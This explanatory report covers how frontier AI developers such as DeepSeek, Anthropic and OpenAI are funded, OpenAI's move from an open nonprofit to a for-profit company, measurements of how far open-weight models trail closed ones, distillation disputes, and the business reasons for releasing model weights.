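Liang once said that "money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. But in June 2026 DeepSeek completed its first funding round, raising about 51 billion yuan ($7 billion), according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Liang himself contributed about 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates about 5 billion.

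DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan ($15 billion) in a second round in November, more than twice the initial target of 50 billion reported in The Straits Times's *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). State-owned investors provided more than a fifth of the round. Company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list China Mobile and China Telecom among the backers. DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027.

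The two rounds together raised nearly 4,000 times the reported cost of V3's final run. In 2024 a medium-sized hedge fund could fund a company that got close to the frontier, but DeepSeek now needs outside investors, like other AI companies.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from wealthy donors, but its leaders soon found they needed far more. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Microsoft was then worth over $1 trillion and had research laboratories around the world, and the LessWrong post about Google had named it as another contender. Kahn interpreted the investment as a quiet admission that Microsoft's own AI research was falling short, which would mean that money alone was not enough.

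Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it also got much of its money from companies building competing models. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Microsoft and several chip companies bought shares as well.

These investors also supply Anthropic with computing and bring it customers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much computing it uses. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft produced about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic did not have to own data centres or a worldwide sales force when it started, because it could pay to use its investors'.

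The two newcomers are therefore evidence that advanced AI takes a great deal of money, but not that those who already had the money would build it. A forecaster in 2010 could have mostly predicted which companies would pay for advanced AI, but would have found it much harder to guess who would build it.

The money also may not have come first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale documents, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Most of the money it raised therefore cannot have paid for the models that made it successful. Anthropic built those models with a much smaller amount from investors and with revenue from customers, and the results then attracted the rest. The public share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion.

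Money and capability are linked partly because investors fund whoever has the best models, which makes the link harder to interpret. Early investment was still necessary, since nobody would have lent Anthropic thousands of chips for free, but a company's total funding in 2026 is more than it needed to build a leading model.

### Talent, focus and reluctance to release

If Google, Microsoft and Meta had the money all along, something else must explain why smaller companies overtook them. One obvious possibility is that researchers chose to work elsewhere. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create the image-recognition program that set a record in 2012, was working at Google Brain in 2015. That summer he had dinner with Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who were discussing a new organisation for open research that no single company would control. Sutskever left Google to become the new organisation's chief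 scientist. Google could certainly have afforded to keep him, so he evidently wanted more than money.

But hiring talent took money. Kahn reported that top researchers earned six-figure and sometimes seven-figure salaries, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm partly so that it could offer them stock options. Talent also doesn't explain Facebook's record, since LeCun was at least as eminent as anyone at OpenAI. Headcount doesn't explain OpenAI's record either, since in January 2020 it had 120 researchers, while DeepMind employed about 900 people in all.

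Focus better explains what OpenAI did with those 120. It concentrated on making neural networks larger when few researchers elsewhere believed that this would lead to general intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw no evidence that a larger network would suddenly acquire common sense, and the computer scientist Ben Recht asked whether OpenAI had heard of diminishing returns. Recht was right that the returns diminish, as the scaling laws show, but they were still worth paying for. Google spread its computers and staff over many projects and two AI laboratories. It merged the laboratories in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that Google itself thought it had been too divided.

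Hindsight could be misleading here. A small company that bets everything on one idea looks focused if the idea works, and most people never hear of it if the idea fails. Uber and Salesforce also had AI laboratories in 2020, and neither became a leading developer. Too few companies have succeeded for anyone to separate good judgement from luck.

OpenAI reached the public first because Google was reluctant to release its own model. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not made it generally available when ChatGPT came out. Google had more to lose than OpenAI. People rely on it for correct information, and a chatbot that invents facts could damage that trust. A chatbot that answers questions directly may also leave less room for the advertisements that pay for the search engine.

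But small developers can hesitate too. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news. It released the full version nine months later, after seeing little evidence that anyone had abused the weaker ones. Reluctance can also only explain a delay at a company that already has something to release, as Google did. It does not explain why Microsoft paid another company in 2019 to build what its own laboratories had not.

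## Why did OpenAI give up being an open nonprofit?

OpenAI's founders wanted to build advanced AI without shareholders and to publish most of what they learned. OpenAI took on investors within four years, and within eight it was keeping even the size of its models secret. Its history is the closest thing we have to a test of whether an open nonprofit can pay for frontier AI.

### The promise and the pledge

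In its December 2015 announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported the same day that the founders were uneasy that commercial interests ultimately guided AI research, even though researchers often shared their work.

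The announcement also said the funders, among them Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, had planned to raise $100 million. Less than three weeks before the launch, Musk told Brockman they needed a much bigger number to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever the others did not provide.

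Donors gave far less than the $1 billion pledged. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) reported raising less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly $135 million in total, or about a seventh of the pledge. OpenAI published these figures during a dispute with Musk, but the amount for Musk roughly agrees with the $38 million that Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, reported from the trial.

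### Open for the time being

The founders' emails show what they were thinking. OpenAI published two selections in 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, and others became public through the case. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in chronological order. The record is incomplete because both sides had an interest in which emails the public read, and much of the bargaining took place in calls and meetings.

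The correspondence begins in May 2015, when Altman wrote to Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology on behalf of the world. In June he expected an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back, and Musk agreed.

Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the record sent Musk the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open* and warned him that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that if an AI can improve itself very quickly, and a safe one is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote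 that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

OpenAI quoted this exchange in 2024 as evidence that Musk had never expected it to give everything away. The quotation stops just before Sutskever's next remark, that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI needed a way to attract researchers because it could not match its rivals' pay. In February 2016 it was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Facebook had verbally offered one member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year.

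The founders' private plan was narrower than many readers of the announcement would have assumed, but they did not hide it completely. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term but might later hold back something dangerous. He wrote that it would always give away the benefits, but did not explain how.

### The computing estimates of 2017

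In February 2016 Sutskever thought that AI mainly lacked ideas, which came from top people, and that huge computing clusters were useful but less important. Goertzel and many of the researchers at AGI-09 had held a similar view. By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind.

His reason was technical. A large cluster used to let a company run many experiments at once, but it could not make a single large experiment run faster, so Google had little advantage over a good university. New methods had since let researchers spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and an experiment 100 times bigger could now finish in a similar time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI was finding this out with a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2.

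In July he told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year. Spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe" that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI.

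Donors could easily have paid the $12 million, but the founders were worried about the costs in later years, which they still underestimated. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 alone are about five times Sutskever's figure for the whole project.

That summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. Musk had doubted the nonprofit structure even before the launch, when he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. Brockman sketched a path in which OpenAI would be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company that also made hardware, and finally a government project, for which he wrote two question marks instead of a date.

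### The quarrel over control

The founders could not agree on who would run the company. OpenAI (2024) says in a second selection of emails, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and absolute control. Musk's own email is a little milder, saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew, until he had about a quarter of the votes on a board of 16.

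Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted Musk's terms. On 20 September 2017 they wrote to him that the structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, and that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a startup. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

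For a while everyone went back to the nonprofit. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, told Musk how much the others thought donors would give. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions but was unsure about more. He also mentioned that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Altman suggested $100 million, but Karnofsky had not firmly committed.

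By January 2018 the founders had considered and dropped the idea of selling a new digital currency to the public. Brockman told Musk in an email that the wealthy people they had spoken to had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He also wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its moral standing was its "biggest tool".

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, made the strongest case against carrying on as before. He put DeepMind's expenses for 2016 at about $250 million, excluding computing, which is nearly twice what OpenAI's donors gave in total. Google's parent company could pay for this out of a profit of about $20 billion. He thought OpenAI could not raise enough to compete, and that continuing to publish might make matters worse, because Google could immediately copy any advance and apply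 it on a larger scale. Six months earlier, Sutskever had listed DeepMind's use of an OpenAI algorithm among the team's achievements, but by Karpathy's argument it showed OpenAI doing free research for the company it was supposed to counterbalance.

Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for the research by selling self-driving cars. Musk agreed, but the others did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. He said OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that without a dramatic change its chance of being relevant next to Google was 0%.

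### Investors arrive

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement. It said that OpenAI would need many billions of dollars for computing and staff in the coming years, and that "we haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". Hoffman and the investment firm Khosla Ventures led the first round of investment.

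Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In 2016 it had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI evaluate and promote some Microsoft products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition within days. The 2019 investment tied OpenAI to Microsoft far more closely than the earlier deal had, and in January 2023 Microsoft promised it a reported $10 billion more.

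### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI published less about each new generation of its language models, and the reasons it gave also changed.

| Model | What OpenAI made public | Its reasons for keeping back the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | A paper and a small version; the full weights nine months later | Misuse, especially fake news |
| GPT-3 (2020) | A paper giving the model's size and training compute; paid access but no weights | Misuse, the difficulty of running so large a model, and the need for income |
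| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results and a discussion of risks; no size, training data or training compute | Competition and safety |

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model looks like a genuine safety measure, since OpenAI reversed it when little abuse appeared. It also fits the April 2018 draft of OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

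The motives are harder to separate for GPT-3. Keeping the weights private let OpenAI cut off customers who abused the model. But selling access also brought in money, which would have been a good reason to do it even if nobody had worried about misuse. OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its largest investor, in September 2020.

Competition explains more of OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4. Fear of misuse is a reason to withhold the weights, but it is hard to see how knowing the number of weights would help a criminal. It would help a rival work out what to build and what that will cost. Secrecy could also serve safety, because helping rivals could speed up a race in which everyone takes less care. But Sutskever said in an interview at the time that competition was the more important reason, although he expected safety to overtake it.

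Sutskever made the safety argument in January 2016, when OpenAI had no product and lived on donations, so it would be unfair to call it an excuse that OpenAI invented once it had something to sell. Investment gave the company another reason to become less open, as he already expected it to, and probably made this happen sooner.

### The search for more money

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The change removed the limit on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit a large stake. It also made OpenAI look more like a company that ordinary investors could buy shares in.

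In March 2026 investors committed $122 billion in a single round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*. The $122 billion is about 900 times the total of all the donations. In June, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step, OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for selling shares to the public (AP, 2026). OpenAI had not yet decided on a date, and announced the filing because it expected a leak, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*.

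Raising money became harder in the autumn. In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but demand was weak and it lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early November it had reportedly raised the first $11 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). According to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), the round was still open on 1 December, and OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, including pay in shares. OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027. Brockman said in November that he thought it would be ready in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026).

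### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity" and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself, and that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

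After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates therefore differed, and IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) places them between August 2021 and August 2022.

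The emails make it hard to believe Musk's claim that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. He had the draft announcement of the for-profit arm in March 2019, and when the news came out he asked only that OpenAI state clearly that he had no financial interest in it. He did complain in October 2022, after seeing that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, and called it "a bait and switch".

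The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise. Musk had filed his claims too late, so the court did not have to decide whether his gifts created a duty to stay a nonprofit, whether the restructuring breached it or whether anyone had profited unjustly, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat, Vowing to Appeal* (2026). CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, and that one argument for it was that it had created value for the nonprofit. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on that. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. An appeal that xAI had brought there by July is a separate case about trade secrets.

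### Could donations have been enough?

A ruling on Musk's claims would have addressed what was promised, not whether OpenAI could have raised enough money without investors. The evidence on that question is mixed.

OpenAI was not about to run out of money when it created the for-profit arm. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. That would have been long enough to reach GPT-3, which appeared in 2020 and was cheap by later standards. Cottier and colleagues' estimates imply that developing it cost less than $10 million, including research staff. Donors had given OpenAI more than ten times that amount. But the estimates leave out the price of buying the chips, which Microsoft owned.

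GPT-4 would have been harder to fund with donations, because it used $800 million worth of hardware. A very successful appeal to donors, of the kind Brockman and Sutskever imagined, might have paid for one such model on rented computers, but not for the $5 billion of research computing in 2024. Musk was therefore right about what staying at the frontier would cost, but too pessimistic about what several hundred million dollars could do over the next few years.

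The founders never made that appeal, so nobody knows how much it would have raised. OpenAI received so little partly because its most important donor, who had promised to make up any shortfall, stopped paying during an argument about control. The founders also had their own reasons to prefer investors. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI almost always lost people over pay. A company can offer its staff shares. He and Sutskever had also admitted to thinking about their own returns, though Altman later said he had never held any shares.

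This makes OpenAI good evidence that a nonprofit with a handful of wealthy donors could not have kept up with Google into the mid-2020s. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of nonprofit, such as one with a large endowment or government backing. It is also little evidence that openness itself was unaffordable, because the founders had agreed to become less open almost two years before they asked anyone to invest. Even if donors had paid for everything, OpenAI would probably have stopped publishing its most capable models.

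## Can openly released models keep up, and why do companies pay for them?

OpenAI stopped publishing its best models, but other companies have released the weights of models nearly as good as the ones it sells. Most of these companies have much less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic. It isn't obvious how they keep up, or why they pay to build models and then give them away.

### How far behind are they?

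The *open-weight lag* is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the lag for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a similar estimate for hacking. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run a machine-learning test called WeirdML, compares results from 17 tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between releases with similar scores.

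| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Combined score on many tests | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Combined score on many tests | about 4 months |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, two open models from 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
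| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | One general index | about 3 months |

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then looked back for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, and averaged the gaps. Test scores are partly luck, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It counted a closed model as clearly better only if the open model beat it in fewer than 5% of the recalculations, which is generous to open models. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

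For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5). Given the margin of error, its score could be anywhere from about 148 to 159, so it is unclear exactly which closed model it had caught up with.

The rise from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind. The first figure is an average over almost three years, and the second covers only five months.

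Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't look up, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. An open model that matches a product four months after its launch may therefore be much further behind what the company has in its laboratory.

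The WeirdML team set score levels on each test, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open one reached each level. The lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, so developers of open models have probably trained them, deliberately or not, on questions like those in the public tests. But testers often keep private questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.7 also made most of the decisions about which comparisons were fair, although the team checked its work and overruled it in places.

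AISI ran its own tests, which avoids some of these problems. It gave each model 70 hacking tasks and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and a model may simply lose track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter.

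AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April 2026. The first test of this came when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model released in July. In a test of exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the best open-weight model for hacking when GLM-5.2 came out.

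Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is getting shorter. The WeirdML team found that it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues say that it has halved with each era of language models. They divide the history of these models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. Open models took well over a year to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues consider the first reliable agent.

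Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and this trend depends on when the third era starts. If it starts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, catching up took six months, well over half of 8.5. The cycle they describe is more useful. A closed model jumps ahead with a new method, others work out how it was done, and the gap shrinks until the next jump. An average lag of four months can include times when open models have almost caught up and times when they are far behind.

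The lag also depends on when it is measured. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of Raschka's figures, gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 64 days when it came out in November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open model had improved on Kimi K3.1 Pro since.

### How followers catch up

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The scaling laws suggest this should put the two Chinese companies far behind, but they and other followers have several ways to make up some of the difference.

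Developers of open models can use other people's research, of which Google's paper on the transformer was the most valuable example. Even the release of a closed model helps them, because it proves that its capabilities are achievable. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, several companies produced their own within months.

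Followers can also invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers, and a way to do the trial-and-error training that produced R1 with less computing power. But the leaders read DeepSeek's papers, and they may gain more from a new method because their training runs are larger.

Researchers also carry knowledge between companies. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a much smaller French company. Others go the opposite way with good reason, since a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic but between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

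*Distillation* helps the follower more than the leader. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics competition. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, so a very small model can't learn everything the stronger model can do.

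Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas V3, the model R1 was built on, was trained on nearly 4,000 times as many. The comparison makes distillation look slightly more efficient than it is, because the Qwen models trained on R1's outputs had already been trained extensively. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way.

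Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a trailing developer needs by a factor of several, but less than tenfold. The evidence for this is weak. For example, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its method.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell how much a follower has copied. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that the model was competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale and changing its connection methods to avoid detection. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s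 Fable to build Kimi K3*.

The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's uneven results fit the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking questions, so anyone who trains on Claude's answers will get few good examples of hacking, and hacking is where Kimi K3 was weakest. This is suggestive but not proof, because Moonshot may have cared more about ordinary programming, or the hardest exploits may need a stronger model.

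If open models depend on closed ones to this extent, their small lag is weak evidence of what open development could achieve alone. Closed developers paid for the experiments that showed what works, and perhaps for some of the training data. Copying also gets a follower close to the leader but not past it. In Epoch AI's records from 2023 onwards, every model at the frontier came from the United States, and Chinese developers were always at least four months behind.

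The leading closed companies could make copying harder by offering their best models only to selected customers. Open developers would then have to do more of their own research, and the lag would probably grow. It wouldn't grow indefinitely, because they have good researchers and can still learn from published work. Anyone who expects open models to stay four months behind is assuming that closed companies will keep selling their best models to almost anyone.

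### Who makes the open models?

On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December 2026. It scored 337 points, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Companies fund nearly all its serious competitors. Nonprofits and public institutions have released a few models, mostly smaller ones.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Main source of the developer's money |
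|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Investors, including Alibaba, and customers |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Shareholders and customers |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | A hedge fund at first, then outside investors |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Advertising |
| Ergo | Amazon | Cloud computing and online shopping |
| Nemotron models | Nvidia | Chips |

Mistral, the maker of Mistral Large 4, is the best-known European company to release open-weight models, and it also relies on investors and business customers for money. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

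These companies share less than "open source" once meant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the official definition of open-source AI requires.

### Why would a company give away a costly model?

Economists call two products *complements* when people use them together, such as printers and ink. If one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A company that makes money from ink has a good reason to want cheap printers, even if it has to build them itself.

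Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in November 2015. Stratechery's *TensorFlow and Monetizing Intellectual Property* pointed out that Google kept its data and data centres, which were much harder to copy. Outsiders would improve the software for free, and the next generation of engineers would learn to use it, which would make recruitment easier. Google had done something similar with Android, its free operating system for phones, which protected its search business and the advertising that pays for it. Soon after TensorFlow's release, a researcher wrote in The Conversation that technology companies wanted others to build on their technology, partly because they could later buy those that succeeded.

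The same decision can be sensible for one company and ruinous for another. Suppose three companies each spend $1 billion training equally good models.

The first company sells access to its model. If it keeps the weights private, customers pay it $3 billion and running the model costs $1 billion, which leaves $2 billion. If it publishes the weights, other companies will sell the same model for little more than the running cost, and the first company will earn only $0.3 billion.

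The second company sells advertising and uses the model in its own apps, where a closed model adds $1.5 billion to its profits. If it publishes the weights, outside engineers find improvements that save it $0.3 billion. Cheaper AI also leads people to make more posts and advertisements, which earns the company another $0.2 billion. Rivals who use the model cost it $0.1 billion, so the model's total contribution to profits rises to $1.9 billion.

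The third company sells $50 billion worth of chips. Few people want to buy access to a model from it, so a closed model would earn $0.2 billion. A free model increases demand for its chips by 4%, or $2 billion, which adds $1.2 billion in profit at a 60% margin.

| Billions of dollars | Sells access | Sells advertising | Sells chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned from a closed model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
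| Earned from an open model | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gain from publishing the weights | −1.7 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Left after training costs, if closed | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Left after training costs, if open | −0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

The company that sells access would train the model only if it could keep the weights private, while the chip maker would train it only if it could publish them. The advertiser makes money either way, but modestly more by publishing. It would do better to keep the weights private if rivals used the free model to take more than $0.5 billion from it, instead of $0.1 billion.

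Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, whoever made the models. It also benefits from having many customers instead of a few very large ones that can afford to design their own chips. It is expanding its Nemotron family of open models, and in September 2026 The Next Web reported that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Hugging Face is the website where developers publish most open-weight models, and it hosts more than three million of them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

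Amazon can hope for something similar from Ergo, since many people who download a large model will rent computers to run it. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* quotes Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, who thinks that open models may bring work to a company's cloud service and hardware but that lasting income from this is uncertain.

Companies that sell access to their models sometimes publish weights too, but they protect their sales by keeping their stronger models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The open model scores 140.8 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, so a customer who wanted the better model still had to pay. Google similarly publishes its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed.

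Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are harder to explain this way, because they sell access to their models but still publish the best ones. They are newcomers competing with much better-known companies. A German bank is unlikely to send its documents to an unfamiliar company's servers in Beijing, but it may be willing to run that company's model on its own machines. Publishing the model makes the newcomer famous and probably loses it few sales. R1 made DeepSeek so famous that Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, gave up its commitment to closed models.

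The method has attracted users, at least among programmers who compare models from different companies. In the latest week for which UA.News had figures, Chinese developers' models handled 73% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and American developers' models handled 19%. The general public still mostly chooses American products, which had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

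Governments may also encourage open release. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration, while accusing Moonshot of theft, made a point of supporting open-weight models as necessary for American businesses and researchers. According to Mozilla, Washington had considered banning open models that summer but decided against it. National policy can make openness more attractive to a company, but it does not cover the cost of training.

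### Meta changes its mind

Meta has given the fullest public explanation of why a company would publish its models, and it has also been the least consistent. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published alongside Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg argued that people could keep their data private by running the model themselves, that public scrutiny would make AI safer, and that outsiders would help improve Llama.

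He was also frank about the business reasons. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue. It also did not want to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's phones. But companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama, a rule that excluded its largest rivals.

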